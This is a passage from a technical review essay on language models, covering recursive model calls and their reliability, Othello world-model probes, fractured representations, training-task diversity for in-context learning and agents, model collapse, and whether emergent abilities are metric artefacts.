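| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
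| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Much of the improvement comes from keeping the input outside the context, which requires no recursive calls. Recursive calls helped most on the two OOLONG tests, where code can't replace reading each entry. Greater recursion depth clearly helped GPT-5 only on OOLONG-Pairs, which has just 20 questions. It made Qwen3-Coder worse on OOLONG and CodeQA but better on BrowseComp-Plus. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and at greater depths the models it called made the same kind of errors. In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls, so GPT-5 was not strictly calling itself.

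A reproduction from March 2026 was less encouraging. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two other models on OOLONG and on finding a number hidden in a long text:

| Model and test | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, hidden number | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, hidden number | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

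Depth 2 was worse than depth 1 in three of the four comparisons. It was also far slower. DeepSeek's average time to find a hidden number rose from 3.6 seconds without calls to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. One OOLONG question, only about whether one label was more common than another, took 741.5 seconds. The model kept making calls to check answers it already had, then wrote a long explanation instead of an answer in the required form. In another case, the task was to find the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text, and DeepSeek gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training.

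Wang attributes these failures to "overthinking", but ran each test only once, on 20 questions. DeepSeek's drop from 85% to 70% amounts to three questions, and the smaller differences could easily be chance. DeepSeek scored 0% on OOLONG without any calls, but it had found the answers and written them in the wrong format, so the apparent gain at depth 1 may not reflect better reasoning.

Depth 1 works well in practice, even though the theorems show that a fixed depth is no better than summarising. Yang, Srebro and Li explicitly count this design among the shallow ones, whereas *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes depth 1 as equally expressive as greater depths. The two claims differ because the theorem assumes limited memory at each level, including for the program that controls the model. A Python program without that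 limit can store long lists and manage its own stack, so further levels of calls may make the work easier to organise without making any new computation possible.

### Clean subtasks and reliable answers

Each extra level of calls multiplies the number of answers that have to be right. Suppose each context makes ten calls, depends on all ten answers, and cannot detect a wrong one. If each call at the bottom level is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a system with one level of calls succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99^10). With two levels there are 100 calls at the bottom, and the system succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% reliability per call, the two-level system would still succeed about 90% of the time. Small differences in reliability between models can therefore determine whether an extra level helps.

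Mistakes can also accumulate in ordinary written reasoning, because they remain in the text. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple approximation:

q(t) ≈ q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

Here q is the chance of a mistake when all earlier steps are right, q(t) is the chance at step t, and c measures how much earlier mistakes interfere. If q is 1% and c is 0.05, the chance of a mistake at step 50 is about 11%. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Returning from a subtask discards its working, so a mistake there can harm the rest of the calculation only if it affects the subtask's answer.

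Short tests can miss this kind of damage. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) measured how errors spread along chains of tool calls, in which each call uses the result of the previous one. In chains of four calls, a Llama model with 70 billion weights made six of its seven errors at the last call, where they couldn't affect anything else. A measurable loss from spreading errors appeared only in chains of six. Another model made no errors in 298 steps, so the chains were too easy to show how its errors would spread.

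How a model divides the task matters as much as how reliable each call is. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab gave GPT-5.2 a set of long problems made up of connected subproblems. With depth-1 calls, its overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the prompt included advice on how to split the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect where the division is obvious. They gave eight open models tool calls nested eight levels deep. Accuracy was between 1% and 15% when a model handled all the levels at once, and between 43% and 99% when each model call handled only one level.

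Training can teach a model to divide tasks well. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a model with 30 billion weights to use depth-1 calls on short tasks, then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Its score on the long tasks rose along with its score on the short ones, which did not happen for the same model without calls. A longer OOLONG list, for example, is a new task as a whole but only requires more calls of a familiar kind, each classifying a few entries. Some skills also carried over to different subjects. Training on texts with a similar writing style, for instance, helped the model find similar mathematical problems. These are new combinations of known parts, which is the mildest grade of novelty.

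A system can also make each step more reliable by repeating it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The system asked for each move several times and accepted one only when it had enough votes. It completed the puzzle without error. The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well, because each move is a tiny subtask and votes for it are easy to compare. Voting also relies on the model making different mistakes each time, since an error it repeats consistently would win the vote.

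## Which internal representations form, and whether freedom to form them helps

The conjecture's second ingredient, freedom to form internal representations, can mean two things. The first is that the network learns its own features. The programmer of an ordinary Othello program decides how it stores the board, while a language model starts from random weights and has to learn a way to store the board, if it stores one at all. The second is that intermediate results can stay in the hidden state, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, without being turned into words. A looped model has more of this second freedom than a model that writes out its reasoning, which has to end every step in a token.

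### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "C4". The training data did not include the rules, any depiction of the board, or any statement that C4 is next to C5.

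On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising whole games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

They looked for a board inside the network by training probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations and predict one fact from them, in this case whether a square was empty, black or white. Probes that could only add up weighted activations were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with an extra layer of neurons were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network. However, the same kind of probe was wrong on at least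 25% of squares when it read an untrained copy of the network, so it could not have computed the board that accurately on its own.

Li and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board by changing its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then let the model continue. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce. This is good evidence that the model uses its representation of the board to predict moves, which Krakauer and colleagues had doubted.

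*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler code. A probe for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white needs only weighted sums, and is more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer. The first researchers had looked for the code a person would choose, but the network's code suits its task better because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players.

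Later tests confirmed the basic finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the game and recovered the board layout from all of them. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single models on two versions of Othello at once, such as the standard game and one in which trapped discs disappeared instead of changing colour. The vectors that edit the board in standard Othello worked nearly as well in the altered game, so the model had not built two separate boards. Another pair of games had identical rules, but the names of the squares were shuffled. A single rotation of the vectors translated one game into the other well enough for near-perfect predictions at every layer except the last.

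The model's method for working out its board is less tidy. One neuron in the original network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, point out that this rule covers one spot on the board, whereas a person would use one principle for every line.

It is still unclear how much of the network works like this. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that short if-then rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. Switching off the neurons for a particular pattern of discs mostly worsened the model's predictions of moves that the pattern makes legal, but usually not by much, so other mechanisms must contribute. They also cite later work on circuits that carry changes in disc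 ownership from move to move and don't follow if-then rules.

A lack of recursion may explain some of the local rules. A person keeps track of the game by updating the board after each move. An eight-layer transformer cannot perform as many as 59 updates one after another in a single pass, so it has to use a shortcut.

### A short rule in place of a rich representation

Rule 54 allows a direct comparison between shortcuts and recursion. Finzi and colleagues had transformers predict a row of cells 64 steps ahead. Some wrote the final row directly, while others first wrote intermediate rows at equal intervals. The researchers call the second group "looped", but these models loop by writing text rather than by repeating layers, so they are closer to written reasoning.

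After k steps, a cell depends on up to 2k + 1 cells of the earlier row. Writing more rows therefore makes each prediction simpler:

| Rows written, including the last | Steps from one row to the next | Earlier cells that can affect one new cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | All 64 |
| 2 | 32 | All 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 33 |
| 8 | 8 | 17 |
| 16 | 4 | 9 |

Only the models that wrote 16 rows beat those that answered directly, and they needed enough computation to do so. With less, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity (the amount of structure they had learned) rose as they received more computation. Finzi and colleagues think the direct models learned to recognise more kinds of glider and predict more of their collisions.

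Above the threshold, writing 16 rows suddenly became the better method and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because these models had learned the short exact rule and applied it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues inferred this from how briefly each model could describe the data, and did not look for gliders or the rule inside the networks.

If this interpretation is right, recursion and rich representation can substitute for each other, because a model needs to learn about gliders only if it can't run the rule. In this experiment, more recursion gave better predictions with less internal structure, whereas the conjecture holds that recursion and rich representation work together. The richer representation, which contained objects that nobody had programmed, came from the models that couldn't run the exact method.

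Such a switch is probably rare outside automata. Finzi and colleagues expect that more computation will usually reveal more structure in natural data, where a short exact rule can seldom be found.

Sometimes no practical amount of recursion gives an exact answer. The same team trained a transformer on the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system in which tiny differences grow exponentially. The model had to predict the state so far ahead that an initial error would have grown about ten-trillion-fold. Knowing the rounded starting state hardly helped. The model still learned the butterfly-shaped region in which the system's state stays, a large-scale pattern not obvious from the equations.

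### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

A network free to form its own representation first has to find a good one. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied this search in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), using Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They tested five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten random starts each, on simple tasks such as repeating a string or continuing a numbered list.

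In each test, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time and then jumped between one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and the next. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute their own set of attention weights, changed at the same time. In the string test, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus, one on the previous token and the other on the token to copy.

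The researchers then tested whether these patterns caused the jump. They ran the later checkpoint on a text, recorded the attention weights of 16 heads, and put them into the earlier checkpoint while it read the same text, leaving its other weights unchanged. This recovered most of the jump, so the rest of the earlier network was almost ready for the task. The test is somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the heads that helped most on that text, and the copied patterns already pointed to the useful tokens.

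In synthetic tasks, researchers could supply the right attention pattern from the start. One task began with 16 random bits. For each output bit, the model had to determine whether a fixed selection of those bits contained an odd number of 1s. The researchers raised the attention scores of the relevant bits in every head. With eight relevant bits per output, the model learned the task in under 1,000 training steps, while a model without this help made almost no progress in 10,000.

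The number of possible patterns may partly explain the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. Choosing one bit or all 16 leaves very few options, and the models learned those cases easily.

Cellular automata gave a similar result. The model had to work out from earlier rows which of 256 rules applied, then predict the next row. The rule always depended on the same three neighbouring cells, but longer rows made them harder to find. With 512 cells per row, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. Models whose attention heads were directed to the right cells began learning after about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

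Less freedom therefore helped a great deal, but only because the researchers had written the tasks and knew the ideal attention patterns. Nobody knows those patterns for ordinary language, so choosing a restriction is risky. Baherwani and colleagues replaced attention with a fixed learned way of mixing positions. Their network learned the bit task about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on automata, probably because it had to learn the three-cell pattern separately for every position.

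Simple synthetic data may help a model find a pattern without showing it the pattern directly. In a small test with four random starts, training first on neural cellular automata or brackets tended to make models able to repeat an earlier phrase sooner, but did not consistently help with numbered lists. The main study covered only basic abilities in models with fewer than a billion weights. More advanced abilities may depend on something other than attention.

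### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues raise the broader objection that a network can perform perfectly and still have a poor internal representation. Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network generated each picture by turning the coordinates of each pixel into its colour. The picture therefore showed the network's entire behaviour, and researchers could also draw the activity of every hidden neuron as a picture.

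One of these pictures was a skull. Kumar and colleagues replaced the weights of the network that drew it with random ones, then used gradient descent to train the network to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked identical. However, the evolved network's neurons showed symmetrical patterns from the early layers on, and some corresponded to parts such as the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides matched only in the final layer, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing one weight in the evolved network could alter the height of the mouth and leave the rest intact, whereas a similar change in the trained network distorted the whole skull.

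Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because several unconnected parts represent one idea, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) puts this in causal terms: two representations can give the same results in everything we observe but different results when somebody intervenes.

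The evidence from language models is much more limited. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten instead of nine when the items were three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues say they don't know whether it has learned one counting procedure or separate procedures that cover more cases.

They also concede that more varied data might lead a network to unify its representation. The skull network learned only one picture, so its training did little to favour representing symmetry as a general principle. Chawla and colleagues' results are encouraging because their models shared one representation of the board between different games. A shared board representation can still depend on many local rules, so the result answers only part of the objection.

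Gradient descent may not be the cause either. Networks evolved to reproduce a chosen Picbreeder image, without people guiding the selection, were also needlessly large. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters more. The skull image's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry.

The way a programmer sets up the weights also affects which solution training finds. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi and Xie (2026) trained networks to return their input unchanged, which many settings of the weights can achieve. Writing each table of weights as the product of two tables does not change what the network can compute, but in their experiments it led gradient descent to a different solution, in which all the weights shrank to zero.

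In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the skull study, kept gradient descent but added a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first. Training penalises the first network when its activations are hard to reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours orderly representations. On a Picbreeder butterfly, the hidden neurons became visibly more regular.

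Sheppard and colleagues also tried the penalty on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. On this task, grokking usually comes long after memorisation. With the penalty, transformers took a median of about a twelfth of the usual training steps, over eight runs, to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. That figure doesn't include training the second network, and the method's value for language models is still unknown. As in the attention experiments, a well-chosen restriction made a general solution easier to find.

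*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that an orderly representation also makes a network less likely to lose old skills when it later learns new ones.

### Reasoning in hidden states or in words

The benefits of keeping intermediate results as vectors instead of words are harder to measure. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while a hidden vector contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so words pass on much less information from one step to the next. But words can make a long calculation more stable, because choosing a token removes small errors that might otherwise build up in the vectors. For Rule 54, writing out the state loses no information, since the whole state is a row of 0s and 1s.

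Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, designed a model that does its extra work entirely in hidden states. An ordinary transformer first proposes an output vector, y₀. A second, usually smaller network R then refines it:

y(t+1) = R(y(t), y₀)

The model refines the vector until another round would barely change it or it reaches a set limit, then turns the vector into an answer. A version with 27 million weights learned from about 1,000 examples and solved 91.4% of the very hard Sudoku puzzles and 93.1% of the hard mazes it was tested on. Older chat models that can reason in words, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, scored 0%.

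This comparison is weak evidence about whether reasoning in vectors works better than reasoning in words, because the small model was trained on these puzzles and the chat models are general-purpose. Ordinary transformers also scored 0%, which is better evidence that the hidden refinement itself helped. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to train the same network on the same puzzles, once with written steps and once with hidden ones, and allow both the same amount of computation.

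Hidden reasoning has also been difficult to train. Earlier small models of this kind got worse or failed completely when researchers made them larger, whereas Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's improved. On ordinary text, a model of their design with 770 million weights did better than a standard transformer with 1.3 billion weights trained on twice as much text.

During training, the first network's proposals moved closer to the refined answers. By the end, removing the refinement loop reduced performance only slightly. Recursion had helped train the model, but the first network had learned to make most of the loop's refinements in a single pass.

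## How varied the training must be

A model that trains on only a few tasks can store each one in its weights and never learn a general method. This is why Lee and colleagues used a new automaton for every training sequence. To find out how much variety is enough, researchers need tasks they can count and compare, and often use linear functions.

### Memorising functions or learning the method

A linear function multiplies each input number by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. In the standard experiment, a transformer reads several inputs with their outputs, all from the same linear function, and then has to predict the output for a new input. It never sees the coefficients, so it has to infer the function from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

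Suppose each input has two numbers and training uses only two functions. Function A returns the first number, so its coefficients are (1, 0), and function B returns the second, with coefficients (0, 1). Two methods would do well on these functions.

- Memorising: the model stores A and B, checks how well each fits the examples, and averages them. Each function's weight in the average is proportional to e^(−E/2σ²), where E is the sum of its squared errors and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs.
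- Ridge regression: the model estimates the coefficients from the examples alone, as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X lists the inputs, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise.

Suppose σ² is 0.25 and the examples are the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the hidden function is A, their outputs are 1 and 0. A fits perfectly and B is wrong by 1 both times, so the average is 98% A. If the hidden function instead adds the two numbers, the outputs are 1 and 1. A and B now fit equally badly, and memorising gives their average, (0.5, 0.5). The table shows the predictions for the input (2, 1), first from these two examples and then from ten copies of each.

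| Hidden function | Right answer | Memorising, 2 examples | Ridge, 2 examples | Memorising, 20 examples | Ridge, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in training) | 2 | 1.98 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Sum of both numbers (new) | 3 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 1.50 | 2.93 |

Memorising gives a lower loss on the trained functions, but it does not work on a new function, however many examples the model is given.

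In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers memorise their training functions or learn a method that also works on new ones. The functions had eight coefficients, and the models saw up to 16 examples at a time. Models trained on up to about 64 functions performed as if they had memorised them. As the number of training functions rose further, the models did increasingly better on new functions than memorising would allow.

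The researchers then gave the models more training sequences without adding functions. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, the extra training moved the predictions towards memorising. Above the threshold, it moved them towards ridge regression, even though memorising would still have given a lower training loss. When the functions had 16 or 32 coefficients, the threshold rose only in proportion to the number of coefficients, while the space of possible functions grows exponentially.

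The threshold also depended on the network. A smaller transformer needed only 2,048 to 4,096 functions, presumably because it had less room to memorise. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lowered the threshold, but with some loss of accuracy. Restricting the network can therefore replace some of the variety in training, and a less restricted network may need more variety.

### The number of tasks and the distance between them

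A thousand nearly identical functions are less varied than a thousand very different ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how widely the training functions were spread. They treated the ten coefficients of each function as the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. The training functions all lay within a certain angle of one fixed point, the pole. An angle of 90° covers half the sphere and 180° covers all of it.

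Twelve models were trained, each on a region with an angle between 15° and 180°. Below about 120°, models did well on new functions inside the trained region and worse outside it. From about 120°, models did about equally well everywhere, including on functions directly opposite the pole. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°.

The 120° threshold stayed the same in transformers with two, three and ten layers, and for functions with as few as three coefficients. But a region of 120° covers 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so the models generalized to a fairly small remainder. Even so, the most distant functions in that remainder were 60° from anything in training.

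A perfect predictor that relied on the training distribution would always select a function from the trained region, so it would fail on functions outside that region. The transformers could succeed on those functions only because they did not fit the training distribution perfectly.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models to compare the effect of spread with that of the number of functions, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few functions failed on new ones even inside the trained region. Those trained on many similar functions succeeded only inside the region, and those trained on many widely spread functions succeeded everywhere. However, narrowly trained models needed fewer examples to make good predictions within their own region.

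These angles vary with the task. The change came at about 135° in a classification task, and at about 60° or 135° for one kind of nonlinear function, depending on the choice of coefficients. Researchers have no agreed way to count language tasks or measure the angle between them.

### Variety that speeds up learning

Training on several kinds of task at once can also be faster than training on one. Kwon, Xu and colleagues derived the conditions for this in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), using a simplified one-layer transformer with linear attention, which omits the usual conversion of attention scores into weights.

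Suppose there are 12 input numbers. One family of functions uses inputs 1 to 8 and another uses inputs 5 to 12, so they share four. The comparison is with a single family that uses all 12. Let κ be the fraction of each family's inputs that the other family also uses, which is 4/8, or 0.5, in this case. Training begins with a long plateau, during which the loss hardly changes. The length of this plateau with two families, relative to its length with one, is approximately

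ρ = (1 + κ)/(1 + √κ)

For κ = 0.5, ρ is 0.88, so the plateau is 12% shorter. If the families share nothing (κ = 0) or everything (κ = 1), ρ is 1 and the plateau is no shorter. The plateau shortens most, by about 17%, when κ is about 0.17.

The speed-up occurs because the shared inputs matter in both families, which gives them a stronger training signal. The model learns them first, and this increases a weight that all the inputs depend on, so it then learns the rest quickly. The formula assumes very small starting weights and approximates how the two stages interact. In a check, GPT-2 also learned the shared part of two tasks before the rest, though this does not confirm the exact percentages.

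Kwon and colleagues also proved a limit on what the simplified model can do after training. It succeeds on any function within the span of its training functions, meaning any that can be built by scaling and adding them. For example, a model trained on functions of input 1 and functions of input 2 can handle functions that combine both, although it has never seen one, but not functions of input 3. Outside the span, the error beyond the noise is q sin²θ, where q is the number of trained directions and θ is the angle between the test functions and the span. With ten trained directions and an angle of 30°, this error is 2.5, a quarter of its maximum. GPT-2 also failed on functions outside the span.

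The models therefore succeeded on new combinations of known parts. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the span explains earlier reports of generalisation, but it cannot explain Goddard and colleagues' threshold. Even a 15° region contains functions that span all ten dimensions, yet models trained on it still failed outside it. One likely reason for the difference is that Kwon and colleagues' training data included every function and its exact opposite with equal probability, while a narrow region contains only functions that resemble one another.

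### Training environments for agents

For agents, variety usually means the number of training environments. An environment is a program that sets problems, responds to the model's actions and scores the result.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 text environments, including sorting, Sudoku and integration. They trained each of four language models separately on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and the training set-up was otherwise identical. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that none had trained on. All four models did better when trained on more environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the gain came from the variety of problems rather than their number. However, these problems require only one final answer, whereas an agent usually has to act, look at the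 result and act again.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, came closer to that situation, and more environments did not reliably help. They used models that read both images and text, and their environments included games in which an agent has to find a key or avoid lava. Every model trained on 7,680 samples. The researchers set aside 30 environments for testing, 20 that needed one answer and 10 that needed several steps. These are the results for a model with 4 billion weights:

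| Training environments | Success with one answer (%) | Score over several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30, spread evenly over human-made categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30, selected by the researchers' method | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| The same 30, with written help that gradually disappeared | 22.1 | 16.8 |

Training on all 170 environments used only about 45 samples from each, compared with 256 from each when there were 30. This could explain part of the poor result, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have been fully trained. But the 30 environments spread across human-made categories also had 256 samples each and worked no better overall than all 170, so the choice of environments matters too.

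The selection method first used another language model to list the skills each environment requires. It then favoured environments that added new skills, and avoided those that resembled earlier choices or conflicted with them. Two environments conflict if training on one makes the model worse at the other. Without the check for conflicts, the trained model lost almost all of its advantage over the untrained one.

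Conflicts may also explain why Zeng and colleagues got a better result from large numbers of environments. Zhu and colleagues made text versions of some of their environments and compared one model trained on all of them with separate models trained on one environment each. Mixed training lowered the average score by 1.3% with text but by 10.7% with images, although the underlying tasks were the same.

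*Agent-World* (2026), which built 1,978 environments, reports that agents that use software tools performed better as the number of training environments grew. *EnvFactory* (2026), also studying tool-using agents, reports a larger gain between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85, and interprets this as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller second gain even without diminishing returns.

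The kind of environment matters too. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, carried over well even to a realistic science simulation. Environments that required more planning and contained more information to sort through seemed to help most, but the study covered too few environments to be conclusive.

### Training on the output of earlier models

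Recursion can also take the place of fresh data, with each model training on text written by the one before it. Models trained this way can deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse.

1. People write ten sentences about cars. Nine say "car" and one says "automobile", so the first model learns to use "automobile" 10% of the time.
2. This model writes ten new sentences. The chance that none of them contains "automobile" is 0.9^10, or about 35%.
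3. If none does, the second model learns a probability of zero. No later model can recover the word, because each trains only on its predecessor's sentences.
4. If "automobile" happens to appear three times, the second model learns a probability of 30%, and the next round starts from there.

The probability of "automobile", p, drifts at random until one of the words disappears. We can measure variety as p(1 − p), which starts at 0.09 and shrinks on average by a tenth per round, to about 0.03 after ten rounds. With 1,000 sentences per round, the same loss would take about 100 times as many rounds. Rare words are the most likely to disappear because a sample can easily miss them.

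The same thing happens with numbers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a loop that fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve and fits another curve to the new data. The spread shrinks towards zero, while the average moves further from its original value.

Language models can deteriorate less severely. In an early experiment that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examine, researchers repeatedly trained a model with 125 million weights on its own output. Its perplexity on real text rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Later models also wrote things the first would never have produced.

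### Keeping the original data

The main reply to these findings is that developers can keep the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when each model trained on the original data together with all the synthetic data generated so far. In the car example, the original "automobile" sentence would stay in the pool. The new sentences would make up half of the pool in the first round, a third in the second and a tenth in the ninth, so each round would change the probabilities less than the one before.

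Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "model collapse", for which Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had increased, but the team that replied said collapse had not occurred because the error had stopped growing.

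Researchers broadly agree that models collapse when they train only on synthetic data, and an August 2026 survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, calls this inevitable. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this case unrealistic because AI companies keep their data and add to it, but still take the loss of rare material seriously.

The remaining disagreement is about mixtures of real and synthetic data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that keeping all the data can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely anyway. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that adding new real data in every round prevents collapse if the real data have enough weight in training. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), other researchers have proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is consistent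 with the reply, because a model can stop benefiting from more data without getting worse in every round.

### Why a checker changes the result

All of this assumes that each model trains on everything the previous one wrote. Suppose instead that a program checks the answers first and removes those it finds wrong. If a model answers 100 problems and gets 20 right, 80% of the new training data would be wrong without the check. A perfect checker would leave only the 20 right answers. Even a checker that mistakenly accepts 5% of the wrong answers would leave 20 right and 4 wrong, so about 83% of the data would be correct.

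The checker adds information from outside the model, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero by determining who had won each game. Ordinary sampling adds only chance and the model's own mistakes. The checker doesn't need to solve the problems itself. One of Zeng and colleagues' environments picks a function, calculates its derivative and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The program that checks the answer already has the original function, so it never has to integrate anything.

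However, a checker can only select from what the model produces. If the model never solves a certain kind of problem, the checker has no right answers of that kind to keep. If all 20 right answers are to easy problems, the next model learns nothing about hard ones. Filtering can therefore raise accuracy while reducing variety.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) found that filtering did not always prevent a decline in performance. Its models trained on their own solutions to mathematics problems, using a reward signal to select the good ones. When every round used the same amount of data, performance improved at first and then got worse. When the amount increased from round to round, performance mostly kept rising, although some models still declined after very long training.

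## What larger models show about sudden new abilities

Most of the experiments on recursion, representations and variety used small models so that researchers could change one thing at a time. The best-known reports of emergence, in the sense of a sudden gain with scale, come from much larger models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes in several families, including GPT-3 and PaLM, and found abilities that only the large ones had. Wei's team defined an emergent ability as one that nobody could predict by extending the trend from smaller models, as Hong and Hong (2025) recount in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. The team's examples included arithmetic, translation and telling apart the senses of a word.

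### How a metric can create a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Whole answer right, 30 tokens |
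|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% |

Accuracy per token rises by 0.15 from each row to the next. The score for a ten-token answer barely changes at first, then jumps from 11% to 60%. For longer answers, the jump comes later and is steeper.

The same arithmetic applies to three-digit addition, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights got 1%, 8% and 80% of the sums right. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, those scores would correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Progress seems to speed up when measured by whole answers, from about 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models to about 19 between the last two, but to slow down when measured by digits, from about 19 points per doubling to about 13. The calculation is rough because some answers have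 four digits and one carrying mistake can make more than one digit wrong.

A sum is only useful if every digit is right, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the network improved steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves found that better metrics did not remove every jump. Of the tasks with the most abrupt gains in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, 8% still improved abruptly.

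### Training runs that succeed or fail

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think both sides missed the role of chance. A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Scaling studies usually train one model per size, so they can't show how much the result depends on the seed.

Suppose a failed training run scores 5% on some task and a successful one 90%, and the chance of success rises over five model sizes from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Averaged over many runs, the score rises 17 points with each size. A researcher who trains only one model per size might instead see 5%, 5%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appears suddenly at the third size.

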